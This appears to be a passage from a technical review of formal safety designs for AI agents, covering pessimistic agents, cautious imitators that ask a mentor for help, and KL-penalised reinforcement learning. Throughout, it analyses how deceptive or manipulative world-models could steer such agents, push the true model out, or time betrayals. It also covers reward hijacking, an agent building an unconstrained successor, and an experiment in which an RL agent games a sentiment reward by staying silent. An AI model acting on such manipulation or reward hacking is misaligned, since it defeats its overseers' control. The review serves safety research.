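Apart from the coin example, the formal results give no reason to prefer a pessimistic agent to one that just imitates the mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the pessimist would outperform many human mentors. Roughly, an agent with β at 0.99 can act on any pattern in its observations that is more than 99% likely to be real. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit such patterns.

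This is plausible for β = 0.99. We can infer little from it about an agent whose β has nineteen nines after the decimal point, because that agent would have to be far more certain before it acted on a pattern.

They also argue informally that pessimism can discourage an agent from hijacking its reward. Suppose reward depends on which keys someone presses in one world-model, and on how satisfied the operators are in another. Honest work has a value of 0.7 in both, while seizing the keyboard has a value of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. AIXI might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both world-models in its set gives the takeover a worst-case value of at most 0.1, so it keeps working.

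The argument works only if the set includes the world-model about satisfaction. A program for satisfaction has to find some quantity in a simulated person's brain, which could easily take more bits than reading a keyboard. If it takes 200 bits more, its weight is about 10^60 times smaller, and ordinary experience never makes up the difference. Cohen expected the required β to be much lower than for a formal guarantee about everyone's death, but 0.99 may still be far too low. Cohen and Hutter themselves say that the worrying half of this argument should count for more than the reassuring half.

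A world-model in the set may also contain a reasoner that makes deliberate threats. This raises the separate question of whether manipulation can do more harm than making the agent too cautious.

### A larger penalty in place of a worst-case set

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent pursues the same goal with a simpler rule. It plans with the mixture of all world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is very large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a great deal to lose from anything new, which is why the paper's title refers to golden handcuffs. If no policy has an expected value above −1, a mentor acts.

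Suppose an event has just occurred for the first time, and the mixture gives a one-in-a-million chance that every reward from now on will be −L. If L is 2 million, the expected value is at most about −1, and the mentor takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen call the 2020 safety bound looser because it depends on the complexity of the true environment, μ. The earlier proof requires a single altered copy of μ to have enough weight to enter the worst-case set. In a mixture, the altered copies of all world-models add up, and their total share depends only on how simple the event E is. The agent never causes E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that tests for E and C is a constant. This condition does not include w(μ) or a failure probability.

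They also bound performance at finite times. The agent calls a random mentor for exploration with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and each call lasts for a slowly growing number of steps. Over T steps, the number of times at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows hardly faster than T^(2/3). The expected number of steps at which it defers for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ))

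If K(E) + C is 50, L must be about 10^15. With γ at 0.99 and w(μ) at 2^−1000, the bound is about 8 × 10^19 steps. This is only an upper limit, but every moment is a new event for this agent too, so a large L would still leave the mentor in charge for a very long time.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good new events from bad ones. The agent may be unable to produce results that require more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who takes over afterwards may be unable to stop that successor. The guarantee would cover building the first successor if a short enough program could recognize one. Any agent that people could run would also need an approximate predictor. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives a counterexample in which matching the ideal agent's decisions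 to defer does not ensure that the approximate agent avoids the unprecedented event.

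## Whether manipulative world-models can only make a pessimist more cautious

The worst-case rule looks like a natural defense against manipulation. If a manipulative world-model predicts a high reward for a dangerous action, a single world-model in the worst-case set that predicts a low reward is enough to override it. If the manipulative world-model predicts a low reward, the agent seems only to become more careful. In the 2021 discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which is mainly about the imitator, Cohen suggested that the pessimistic agent had perhaps already dealt with rogue world-models for reward-seeking agents, although without finite-time error bounds.

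### Why more world-models seem to mean more caution

The argument is as follows.

1. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest value that any world-model in the set gives it. Adding a world-model to the set can lower this value but never raise it.
2. The highest worst-case value of any policy, Y, therefore cannot rise either.
3. The agent defers to the mentor if X, the value of a sampled mentor-model in a sampled world-model, exceeds Y plus the random number Z. For any given X, a lower Y makes this more likely.
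4. A manipulative world-model in the set can therefore only make the agent more cautious.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that a planner relying on an overconfident model may discover "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. The worst-case rule is good at preventing this failure. *Safety cases for Pessimism* adds that an agent hampered too much by pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically.

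The arithmetic is correct, but it does not follow that manipulative world-models can only make a pessimist more cautious. The agent chooses by comparing policies, so a forecast of bad outcomes under some policies makes the others more attractive.

### Steering by selective bad forecasts

The following example is based on Cohen and Hutter's definitions but does not come from a published source. The agent has three policies, and its worst-case set contains two ordinary world-models. The set then gains a manipulative world-model.

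| Policy | Ordinary model 1 | Ordinary model 2 | Manipulative model | Worst case without it | Worst case with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent chooses A without the manipulative model and C with it. Suppose Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and X is 0.8. The chance of deferring is then (0.8 − 0.7)/2, or 5%, without the manipulative model and (0.8 − 0.5)/2, or 15%, with it. The manipulative model makes the agent defer more often, consistent with the caution argument, but the agent still does what the manipulator wants the other 85% of the time.

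The forecast about C is true, so carrying out C never counts against the manipulative model. Its false forecasts about A and B go untested unless the mentor tries those policies. Suppose the mentor always chooses A, and the numbers in the table are the chances of a reward at the next step. Each trial of A then lowers the manipulative model's weight relative to ordinary model 1 by about 2 bits on average. If the manipulative model starts with 10% of the weight and β is 0.99, about two trials bring it below 1%, where it can drop out of the set. If β has nineteen nines, this takes about 30 trials. If the agent has a 15% chance of deferring at each step, 30 trials would take about 200 steps, and the agent would choose C in about 170 of them. More pessimism therefore keeps the manipulative model in the set for longer after its threat has been refuted.

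If the mentor's policy is worth only 0.5, the agent may never test the threat. X then never exceeds Y, with or without the manipulative model, so the agent never defers. It follows C indefinitely and still matches its mentor's performance, as the performance theorem requires. In general, a manipulator can steer the agent to any policy at least as good as the mentor's without causing any deferral, provided the policy's value is also high enough under the other world-models in the set. The more the agent could outperform its mentor, the more such policies there are.

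Cohen has acknowledged both parts of this mechanism, though not as an objection to the pessimistic agent. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen noted that a treacherous model of a mentor errs once, whereas in reinforcement learning a treacherous model can err repeatedly in its off-policy predictions. Cohen also considered how a treacherous model could still influence an imitator that would catch any open betrayal, by making one of the mentor's usual actions seem less likely and so shifting probability to another that serves its goal slightly better.

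### A small weight is enough for a threat

The closest precedent in the theoretical literature is the "dogmatic prior" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter. This prior keeps AIXI on a chosen policy by assigning high probability to environments where any departure ends all reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds such a prior by pairing every environment with a copy that behaves identically on the chosen policy but punishes departures, and giving the copy much more weight than the original.

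The dogmatic prior steers AIXI by making the threat probable. A threat to a pessimistic agent only has to be in the worst-case set. In the example, if the two ordinary models share the remaining weight equally, the manipulative model needs the following weight to make the agent choose C:

| How the agent plans | Weight that is enough |
|---|---|
| With the mixture | More than 38% |
| With the most probable world-model | More than 33% |
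| For the worst case, β = 0.99 | More than 1% |
| For the worst case, nineteen nines in β | More than about 10^−19 |

Designers could not simply remove this exposure to threats, because the precedent theorem relies on the same kind of threat, which comes from μ_E, the altered copy of the true world-model. The protective threat differs from the manipulative one only in which actions it deters.

A manipulative model also needs very little weight to steer Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, which plans with the mixture but allows for a huge penalty, −L. If L is 10^15 and the model falsely predicts −L for A and B, a weight of about 2.5 × 10^−16 is enough to make C the best policy. The best value falls only from 0.75 to 0.5, far above the −1 at which this agent defers for safety, so the steering does not make it defer more. The agent's randomly timed mentor calls still provide some protection, but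 they can expose the false predictions only if a mentor tries A or B. With γ at 0.99, after a million steps the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting a call, and each call lasts about 230 steps.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that better exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce the harm from bad priors. A Thompson-sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it for a while. The pessimistic agent makes similar draws to decide whether to defer, but the mentor then chooses the action, so threats about actions the mentor never takes remain untested.

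### What limits the steering

A manipulator cannot raise C's worst-case value above the lowest value that any other world-model in the set gives it. If just one of those models gave C a value of 0, the worst-case values of A, B and C would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The agent would no longer choose C, and with X at 0.8 its chance of deferring would rise to 35%. Two manipulators with different goals would also interfere with each other. If a rival gave A and C low values to promote B, all three policies would have a worst-case value of 0.1, and the chance of deferring would again be 35%.

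The precedent theorem also limits the effect of manipulative world-models. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover an unprecedented event, the agent will probably not cause that event, whatever the manipulative models predict, because the theorem assumes nothing about the other world-models in the class.

However, manipulative models may enter the set at a much lower β than the protective copies do. Suppose that μ has half of the total weight, a manipulative model has a thousandth of μ's weight, and the copy of μ that predicts a bad outcome from C has 2^−50 of μ's weight. The manipulative model is certain to be in the set if β is above 0.9995, but the protective copy is certain to be in it only if β is above about 1 − 4 × 10^−16. Between these values, the set may contain the threats against A and B but no warning about C.

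If C has happened many times before, there may be no warning about it at any β. Suppose an agent that orders parts for a factory has often used three suppliers. A manipulative model could steer it to the third by predicting disaster from the other two. A world-model that predicted zero reward after any order from the third supplier would already have lost its weight, because past orders contradicted it. If the harm comes much later, or depends on something the agent cannot observe, the order may look ordinary.

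*Safety cases for Pessimism* gives the example of an arbitrary threat, a world-model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A traveler who avoids the ferry may take the train instead, so a reasoner that wants more people on the train could use the threat. The post treats the threat as an unnecessary drawback of pessimism, which is correct if nobody gains from it.

### A heavy world-model can push a cautious one out

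The pessimistic agent's set of world-models covers a fixed share of the posterior weight, so adding a model with a large weight can push out one with a smaller weight. The caution argument does not account for this, because it adds a model and keeps all the others. In another constructed example, β is 0.95 and a manipulative model is added to the agent's class with as much weight as the other three world-models combined.

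| World-model | Value of policy D | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model 1 | 0.9 | 60% | 30% |
| Ordinary model 2 | 0.9 | 32% | 16% |
| Cautious model | 0 | 8% | 4% |
| Manipulative model | 0.9 | – | 50% |

At first, the set needs all three original world-models to cover more than 95%. The cautious model gives D a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another policy that every model values at 0.5. With X at 0.8, it defers with 15% probability. After the manipulative model is added, that model and the two ordinary ones cover 96%, so the set no longer includes the cautious model. The worst-case value of D rises to 0.9, the agent chooses D, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

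In this example, the manipulative model makes the agent bolder even though it predicts nothing that the ordinary models don't. It only has to take up enough of the coverage, meaning more than 37.5% of the total weight.

### When the truth falls outside the set

The same process can exclude the true world-model. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility for the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If many deceptive models start with more weight than the true one, they could match its predictions until the learner no longer consults it, and then all switch to manipulative predictions at once.

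Cohen was puzzled about how the true model could get pushed out, since the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average. But under the pessimistic agent's rule this can happen even while the true model gains weight. Suppose β is 0.9 and the starting weights are:

- 45% for deceptive models that are each heavier than μ;
- 1% for μ;
- 54% for honest but wrong world-models that are each lighter than μ.

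Models enter the set in order of weight, largest first, so it includes the deceptive models, μ and many of the honest ones. As experience refutes the honest models, the share of μ more than doubles, to 2.2%. But the deceptive models now have 97.8%, so the set reaches the required 90% without including μ.

Cohen's main answer was that the right threshold prevents this. With β above 0.99 in this example, μ always stays in the set, because its share never falls below 1%. In general, the agent keeps every world-model whose share is above 1 − β. But the designers do not know the share of μ, and the protective copies of μ have much less weight than μ. Christiano considers it quite possible that manipulators outweigh the truth by a factor of 2^100 or more. If they did, and a copy had 2^−50 times the weight of μ, then 1 − β would have to be below about 7 × 10^−46 to guarantee that the agent keeps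 the copy.

Koen Holtman, who has also written about safe agent designs, gave a more extreme example in the same discussion. Only one of 10^10 equally weighted models of the mentor is true, and all the others plan to kill the mentor at the same moment. At one setting of its caution parameter, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, so it almost certainly loses the true one. At a stricter setting, it keeps them all and asks the mentor in time. Holtman saw this as a major difference from the pessimistic agent's rule. That rule would do better at moderate settings. With β at 0.99 and ties broken at random, it would keep the true model with 99% probability. But if each rival had slightly more weight than the true model, the rule would certainly exclude the true model unless 1 − β were below 10^−10.

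*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a different way to choose the worst case. Among the world-models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, with an optional penalty for complexity, an adversary picks the one that gives the agent the least reward. The number of manipulators doesn't matter under this rule, because each model is compared only with the best one. But a single manipulator can still exclude other models if its score is far enough ahead of theirs. Suppose the adversary may use models that fall up to 60 bits short of the best score, and a protective copy needs 50 bits more than μ. If a manipulative model predicts as well as μ with a program 100 bits shorter, both μ and the copy are outside the limit.

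If only manipulative models remain in the set, the worst-case rule does not protect against falsely high predictions of value. Suppose they all assign a value of 1 to a disastrous policy. Its worst-case value is then 1, which X can never exceed, so the agent follows the policy with no chance of deferring. The models eventually lose weight because their predictions are false, but the disaster may already have happened.

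This kind of attack needs much more agreement among the models than steering by threats, because a single dissenting model in the set can cancel the promise. Cohen doubted that deceptive models would cooperate, since they cannot interact and a model that defects benefits just as much from the others' cooperation. Hubinger replied that programs that do cooperate must exist, whether or not their decision theory is reasonable. Another participant suggested that some manipulators might prefer a different one succeeding to none succeeding. Cohen expected little of this, because a world optimized by one random manipulator would probably be almost worthless to another.

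The requirement for agreement makes joint false promises much less likely than false threats, since a manipulator can make a threat alone.

### An agent that always defers

If the set of world-models contains many threats, the agent may be unwilling to do anything. *Safety cases for Pessimism* says that an agent cannot act if the adversary can plausibly explain how every action will end badly. For the 2020 agent, this is the zero condition, under which the mentor always acts.

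A single world-model that predicts zero reward for every action soon loses its weight. Its input includes the chosen action but not who chose it, so it cannot easily predict zero reward only for the agent's own choices. If the mentor acts and receives a positive reward, a model that assigned probability one to zero reward loses all its weight. Lasting paralysis therefore requires a succession of world-models, each of which predicts well until a different date and then predicts zero reward for every action.

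Cohen and Hutter prove that the zero condition arises only finitely often, but they do not say how often. A lemma by Ebtekar and Cohen implies that if an event never happens in the real world, then over the agent's whole life, the mixture's probabilities that it will happen at the next step add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) on average. If w(μ) is 2^−1000, this bound is 693. Suppose the event is a reward of 0, and every world-model that predicts this has more than 1 − β of the weight. Each step under the zero condition then adds at least 1 − β to the sum, so there can be at most 693/(1 − β) such steps on average. This is 69,300 steps if β is 0.99, but about 7 × 10^21 if β has nineteen nines.

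Confidence about the distant future can take far longer to develop. Ebtekar and Cohen note that, under a universal prior, confidence that no future reward will ever be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. Their bound for a reward s steps ahead is s times the bound for the next reward, so for a reward 100 steps ahead it is 69,300 instead of 693.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests three ways to reduce these costs:

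- Designers can add training data showing that certain actions are fine.
- They can look for ways to make bad world-models more complex, so that less pessimism is enough.
- They can make the agent pessimistic only about particular questions, such as whether it is telling a lie.

Selective pessimism would also make steering harder. If an agent used the worst case only to judge whether it was lying, and the mixture for everything else, the manipulative model in the first example would need 38% of the weight to steer the agent by ordinary threats. But the designers would have to know which questions matter and have data about them, so they would give up the main attraction of the 2020 theorem, which is that it covers dangers nobody has defined.

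Constant deferral is not always a safe way to fail, either. A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's announcement called the agent an interesting sort of conservative because it won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. Deferral helps in an emergency only if the mentor is available and able to deal with it. Christiano raised a related concern about systems that wait for help when their models disagree. If many of these systems use similar models, they may all stop at once, with too few people to take over.

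The operators of a pessimistic agent may also lose patience and lower β. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen imagined a similar case for an imitator, where treacherous models wait in case its operators quietly relax its threshold after a billion requests for help. Lowering β removes the lightest world-models from the set first, so the protective copies of μ would probably be removed before a heavier manipulator.

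## Imitation that asks for help when models disagree

The pessimistic agent is open to threats because it compares policies by their forecast rewards. An imitator predicts a mentor's next action instead of rewards, and takes that action, so a manipulative model can influence it only through predictions about the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that acts alone when its leading models of the mentor agree and asks the mentor to act when they disagree.

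Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts. This imitator keeps learning throughout its life, without restarts. Its class of mentor-models could contain every program that chooses actions within a time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. The proofs assume that the class includes the mentor's true policy, but the imitator does not need a model of the environment.

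### One step of the imitator

At each step, the imitator chooses as follows.

1. It ranks the mentor-models by posterior weight. As in the earlier designs, these weights change only when the mentor acts.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. The designers set α between 0 and 1.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
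4. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the missing probability, the imitator asks the mentor to choose the action.

Suppose an office assistant can either reply to a message or wait, and the imitator has three mentor-models.

| Mentor-model | Weight | Probability of replying | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
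| C | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α at 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models. The lowest probabilities they assign are 0.1 for replying and 0.3 for waiting, so the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.6. If the mentor then replies, C's weight falls to 1.6% and the imitator drops it. In the same situation again, the imitator would reply with probability 0.6, wait with probability 0.3 and ask with probability 0.1.

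With α at 0.2, C would have been excluded from the start. That would be a mistake if C were the true model, because the imitator would reply without asking for help six times as often as the mentor replies.

### Why a manipulative model cannot act alone

The imitator can take an action only if every model in the set gives it nonzero probability. If the true model is in the set and gives a harmful action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action, even if manipulative models with 99% of the weight assign it probability 1. The disagreement only causes the imitator to ask the mentor for help, and the mentor's response then lowers the manipulative models' weight.

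A manipulative model can still have some influence over ordinary actions. Suppose the mentor replies or waits with equal probability, and a manipulative model in the set predicts a reply with certainty. The lowest probability that any model in the set assigns is 0.5 for replying and 0 for waiting, so the imitator replies half of the time and asks for help the other half. When asked, the mentor chooses to reply half of the time, which brings the total probability of a reply to 75%, up from 50%. The first time the mentor chooses to wait instead, the manipulative model is eliminated because it gave waiting a probability of 0.

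In general, if θ is the probability of asking for help, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the mentor in charge. A manipulator can therefore steer the imitator only when there is some chance that the imitator will ask for help, whereas it can sometimes steer the pessimistic agent without causing any deferral.

In the online discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this argument covers only a model's predictions, and that running a program might also affect the world through physical side effects. The best defense Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that this was worth noting.

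Manipulators can also choose when the imitator asks for help. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* treats this as the problem most likely to rule out the approach, and gives the example of a self-driving car that asks for help just as it needs to swerve. Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases from their results about events by assuming that the environment and the mentor are "fair", meaning that neither's responses depend on who chose the earlier actions. This assumption fails if the car loses a second whenever it asks.

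### The bound on requests

Unlike the pessimistic agent's performance results, the imitator's theorem about requests gives an explicit number:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| · (24 / w(mentor) + 12) / α³

The sum runs over the imitator's whole life, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w(mentor) is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The proof has four steps.

1. Average the predictions of the n heaviest models by weight. If the imitator saw every choice by the mentor, the squared errors of this average would add up to at most 6/w(mentor) + 3 in expectation.
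2. The averages of the top n models and the top n − 1 differ only by the nth model. If both averages are accurate and the nth model has a share of at least α, that model must be accurate too. This step costs a factor of 1/α².
3. The set never contains more than 1/α models, so adding up their errors costs another factor of 1/α.
4. The imitator sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. This turns a bound on squared disagreement into a bound on θ³.

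By a companion theorem, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w(mentor). The designers therefore want α well below w(mentor), but a smaller α allows more requests. If w(mentor) is 0.01 and there are two actions, an α of 0.0001 limits the chance of losing the true model to 1%. The bound on the sum of cubes is then about 5 × 10^15, so it takes about 5 × 10^21 steps before the bound guarantees that the imitator has asked in fewer than 1% of them. Keeping the same 1% limit requires α to shrink in proportion to w(mentor), so halving w(mentor) makes the bound about 16 times larger.

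Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible, but their example suggests that the imitator can do far better than the bound requires. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 models of the travel agent, and α is 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with about 12,300 steps per run calling for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum is about 2 × 10^50.

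The example also shows how cautious the imitator remains. After 1,000 steps of one run, it gave a combination of restaurant features a probability of 0.11, when the true probability was 0.22. The 0.11 came from a model with only about a four-millionth of the weight.

The travel agent's true policy is one of half a million candidates, but a real person's policy would be much harder to include. Cohen argued that including it is still easier than including the whole world, because an imitator can be bigger than its mentor. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* replies that an exact copy of a human brain would be one of at least 10^100 possibilities, even if the brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each. If the candidates include only inexact copies, a manipulative model may sometimes predict better than the best honest one and push it out of the set.

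The same essay notes that nobody can keep the imitator in a safe training environment until it stops asking, because the wait may be as long as a busy beaver number. The wait can be this long even with a finite bound, because the bound limits how much serious disagreement occurs but not when.

### How much likelier a bad event becomes

Each step multiplies an action's probability by at most 1 + θ, so the probability of a whole history grows by at most the product of these factors. If the values of θ along a history add up to 20, the product is at most e^20, or about 500 million. An outcome with a probability of one in 10^15 under the mentor would then still have a probability below one in two million.

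The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee because it must cover events that happen only in histories with unusually many requests. As long as the true model stays in the set, a bad event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as the mentor's probability of it does, but extremely slowly. Cutting the bound by a factor of 1,000 requires the mentor's probability to have roughly ten times as many zeros after the decimal point. A smaller α makes the true model more likely to stay in the set, but it weakens this bound too.

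With the numbers used above, the theorem gives a weaker bound over a million steps than the fact that a probability can at most double at each step. Doubling a million times is a factor of about 10^301,030, so neither bound is useful for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the mentor. But events that the mentor would never cause keep a probability of zero unless the true model leaves the set, so their total risk is at most α/w(mentor), or 1% in the example.

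A result showing that the imitator acts like its mentor can also hold because the mentor is dead. In Koen Holtman's example, discussed earlier, α is too large, so the true model drops out and the remaining models lead the imitator to kill the mentor. Holtman added that requests for help would then return no action, so the imitator would learn to do nothing, which would closely match the dead mentor's behavior.

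### How many requests manipulators can force

Christiano described a case in which an imitator can stay safe only by asking for help at every step, which makes it useless. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted mentor-models, only one of which is true, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 bad models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad model disagrees with all the rest. Every decision therefore splits the models 999 to one, so the imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask every time. The number of requests grows as 1 divided by the prior weight of the true model, which Christiano put at probably less than 2^(−10^14) when the mentor is a person.

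Cohen accepted that the imitator could do no better in this case, and that the proved bound is worse. But Cohen found the case preposterous as a description of early learning. At least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one would fail to predict a given paragraph of text, so each answer rules out a large share of them. The number of requests then grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(mentor), but it can still be large. If each answer supplied 1,000 bits of evidence, collecting 10^14 bits would take 100 billion answers, though ordinary records of the mentor's behavior could supply much of that evidence in advance.

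Early learning removes the incompetent models. Kosoy used a simplified algorithm to show that what remains depends on the ratio of the manipulative models' prior weight to the true model's. The algorithm assumes that there are two actions, that models make definite predictions, that the manipulative models have total weight at most ε, and that the true model has weight at least δ.

1. Discard every model with a weight below δ.
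2. Add up the weight behind each action, counting only models that have made no mistakes so far.
3. If one action leads by more than ε, or nobody supports the other, take it. Otherwise, ask.

While much more than ε of the weight remains, each request removes about half of it. After that, each request removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ more requests can follow. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 10^−9, that means about 10 requests in the first phase and at most about a million in the second. Christiano agreed that this settles the question for mentors who never act at random. For mentors who do, he expected something like (ε/δ)² requests, because manipulators could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors.

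Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. If models are a trillion bits long, he argued, it would not be surprising if an honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective manipulative one, a difference of one part in ten billion. At a billion requests per second, 2^100 requests would take about 40 trillion years. The bound proved for the imitator would be about 10^128, if we again allow a 1% chance of losing the true model.

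Cohen had three replies.

- **The honest model is probably shorter.** Cohen again argued that a manipulative model contains an honest one plus a plan to betray. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If Cohen were right, designers could simply use the shortest model. Cohen agreed, and said the imitator was insurance in case this view was wrong.
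- **One answer can stop one heavy manipulator.** A single model with 2^100 times the true model's weight can betray only once, so it forces only one request. Christiano replied that if one manipulative program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be about 2^100 others that are also shorter, since one could add meaningless bits to the first.
- **Manipulators will choose the same moments.** Some moments are much better for a betrayal than others, and one request can expose every model that betrays at that moment. Spreading out would exhaust the mentor, but no individual manipulator benefits from doing its share.

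Christiano objected to the last reply, arguing that a crowded moment is a bad time for a manipulator to choose for its betrayal. If the imitator is 99.99% likely to ask for help then, a competent manipulator would do better to wait for a less valuable moment when the imitator is less likely to ask. Cohen answered that no such moment exists as long as the true model is in the set, because the betrayal itself causes the imitator to ask.

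I̶n this exchange Cohen is right about safety and Christiano about cost.

If α is low enough, any open betrayal by a manipulative model leads to a request for help instead, but a low α does not limit how many such models there are to cause requests. Neither of them derived the ratio, and neither does Cohen's later argument against reasoners that broadcast predictions, discussed earlier.

Kosoy suggested changing the prior to reduce the ratio. The new prior would draw a program for the physics in the usual way, then pass its output through a randomly wired machine that is usually large. Honest programs need a long output rule to pick out the right data, and under this prior that rule would barely lower their prior probability. Christiano thought a prior could go wrong in many other ways, such as the choice of programming language, and feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

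### Whether an imitator can outperform its mentor

Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, objected that an imitator cannot do much better than its mentor, so people will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if any other method produces superhuman systems. Cohen agreed completely. The hope of outperforming a mentor was also the main reason Cohen and Hutter gave for preferring the pessimistic agent to an imitator.

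One way around this is Christiano's proposal of iterated distillation and amplification. A person works with many copies of an imitator, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the process repeats. Shimi worried that errors would build up from round to round. Cohen replied that the bounds should chain together but would grow.

Christiano asked how many requests for help it would take to keep the risk of catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the mentor's. The number must grow at least as fast as 1/ε, and a team of N imitated people may need an ε of about 1/N. Cohen doubted that the imitator improves on this growth rate, and had not proved that it achieves it.

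### Why staying close to an ordinary imitator is not enough

An agent can also outperform a mentor by pursuing reward with a penalty for straying from an imitator. Developers used this method in the final training of the leading language models of 2024. They first trained a base model to predict human text, then modified it with reinforcement learning, penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This divergence measures how much evidence the new model's behavior would provide that it is not the base model.

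*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitator that plans with the full mixture. Suppose a mentor never presses a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns pressing it a 0.5% probability. An agent that presses the button in 0.5% of cases has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the mentor.

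Their main theorem shows how far an agent can exploit this uncertainty. Let U be the agent's goal, such as total reward, and let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible value, and its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's run is at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d bits

where K is the length of the shortest program for each item, v stands for a number that sets the target value, and d is a small constant. The proof uses altered copies of models, like the proof for the pessimistic agent.

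1. For each mentor-model, consider a copy that behaves identically until E happens, and then searches for a policy that reaches the target value and follows it.
2. The copy's program is longer by at most the number of bits in the formula. If this is 100, the copy has at least 2^−100 of the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the mentor changes their relative weight.
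4. After E, the imitator therefore gives at least about a 2^−100 chance to the mentor becoming a maximizer of U. An agent that acts in this way pays at most 100 bits, and it pays them only once.

The altered copy protected people from the pessimistic agent through the prospect of zero reward. Here it allows the agent to do something the mentor would never do, such as seizing control of the reward channel if that maximizes reward.

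A hundred bits is about 69 nats, the unit machine learning researchers often use. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token, or piece of a word, reaches 69 nats after about 7,000 tokens. More training data barely helps, because it only makes the simplest new event slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

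### A language model that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received this rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The limit on the agent's total divergence was either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

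The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing back. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which staying silent used almost none. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the unmodified teacher over the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat agent in 89%.

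An allowance of 10 nats can turn a behavior with a 1 in 22,000 chance into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence, so they conclude that the agent was further from human behavior than from the base model. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it, and internet text may include blank forms and broken transcripts.

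Longer conversations with the same total allowance did not make the silence less frequent, and with an allowance of 20 nats they made it more frequent. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that an imitator tends not to rule out simple behavior and that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether the best ways to get reward are themselves simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

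### Staying close to the cautious imitator

The proposed fix is to measure the agent's divergence from the 2021 imitator instead. As long as the true mentor-model is in its set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. A policy's divergence from the mentor is therefore no greater than its divergence from the imitator. In the button example, the imitator gives pressing a probability of zero, so no finite limit on divergence lets the agent press the button.

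The cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than 1. No policy is close to the imitator in that case, so the agent must be able to ask for help instead of acting. Manipulative models can force these requests as before, so this fix has the same problem with the 2^100 ratio.

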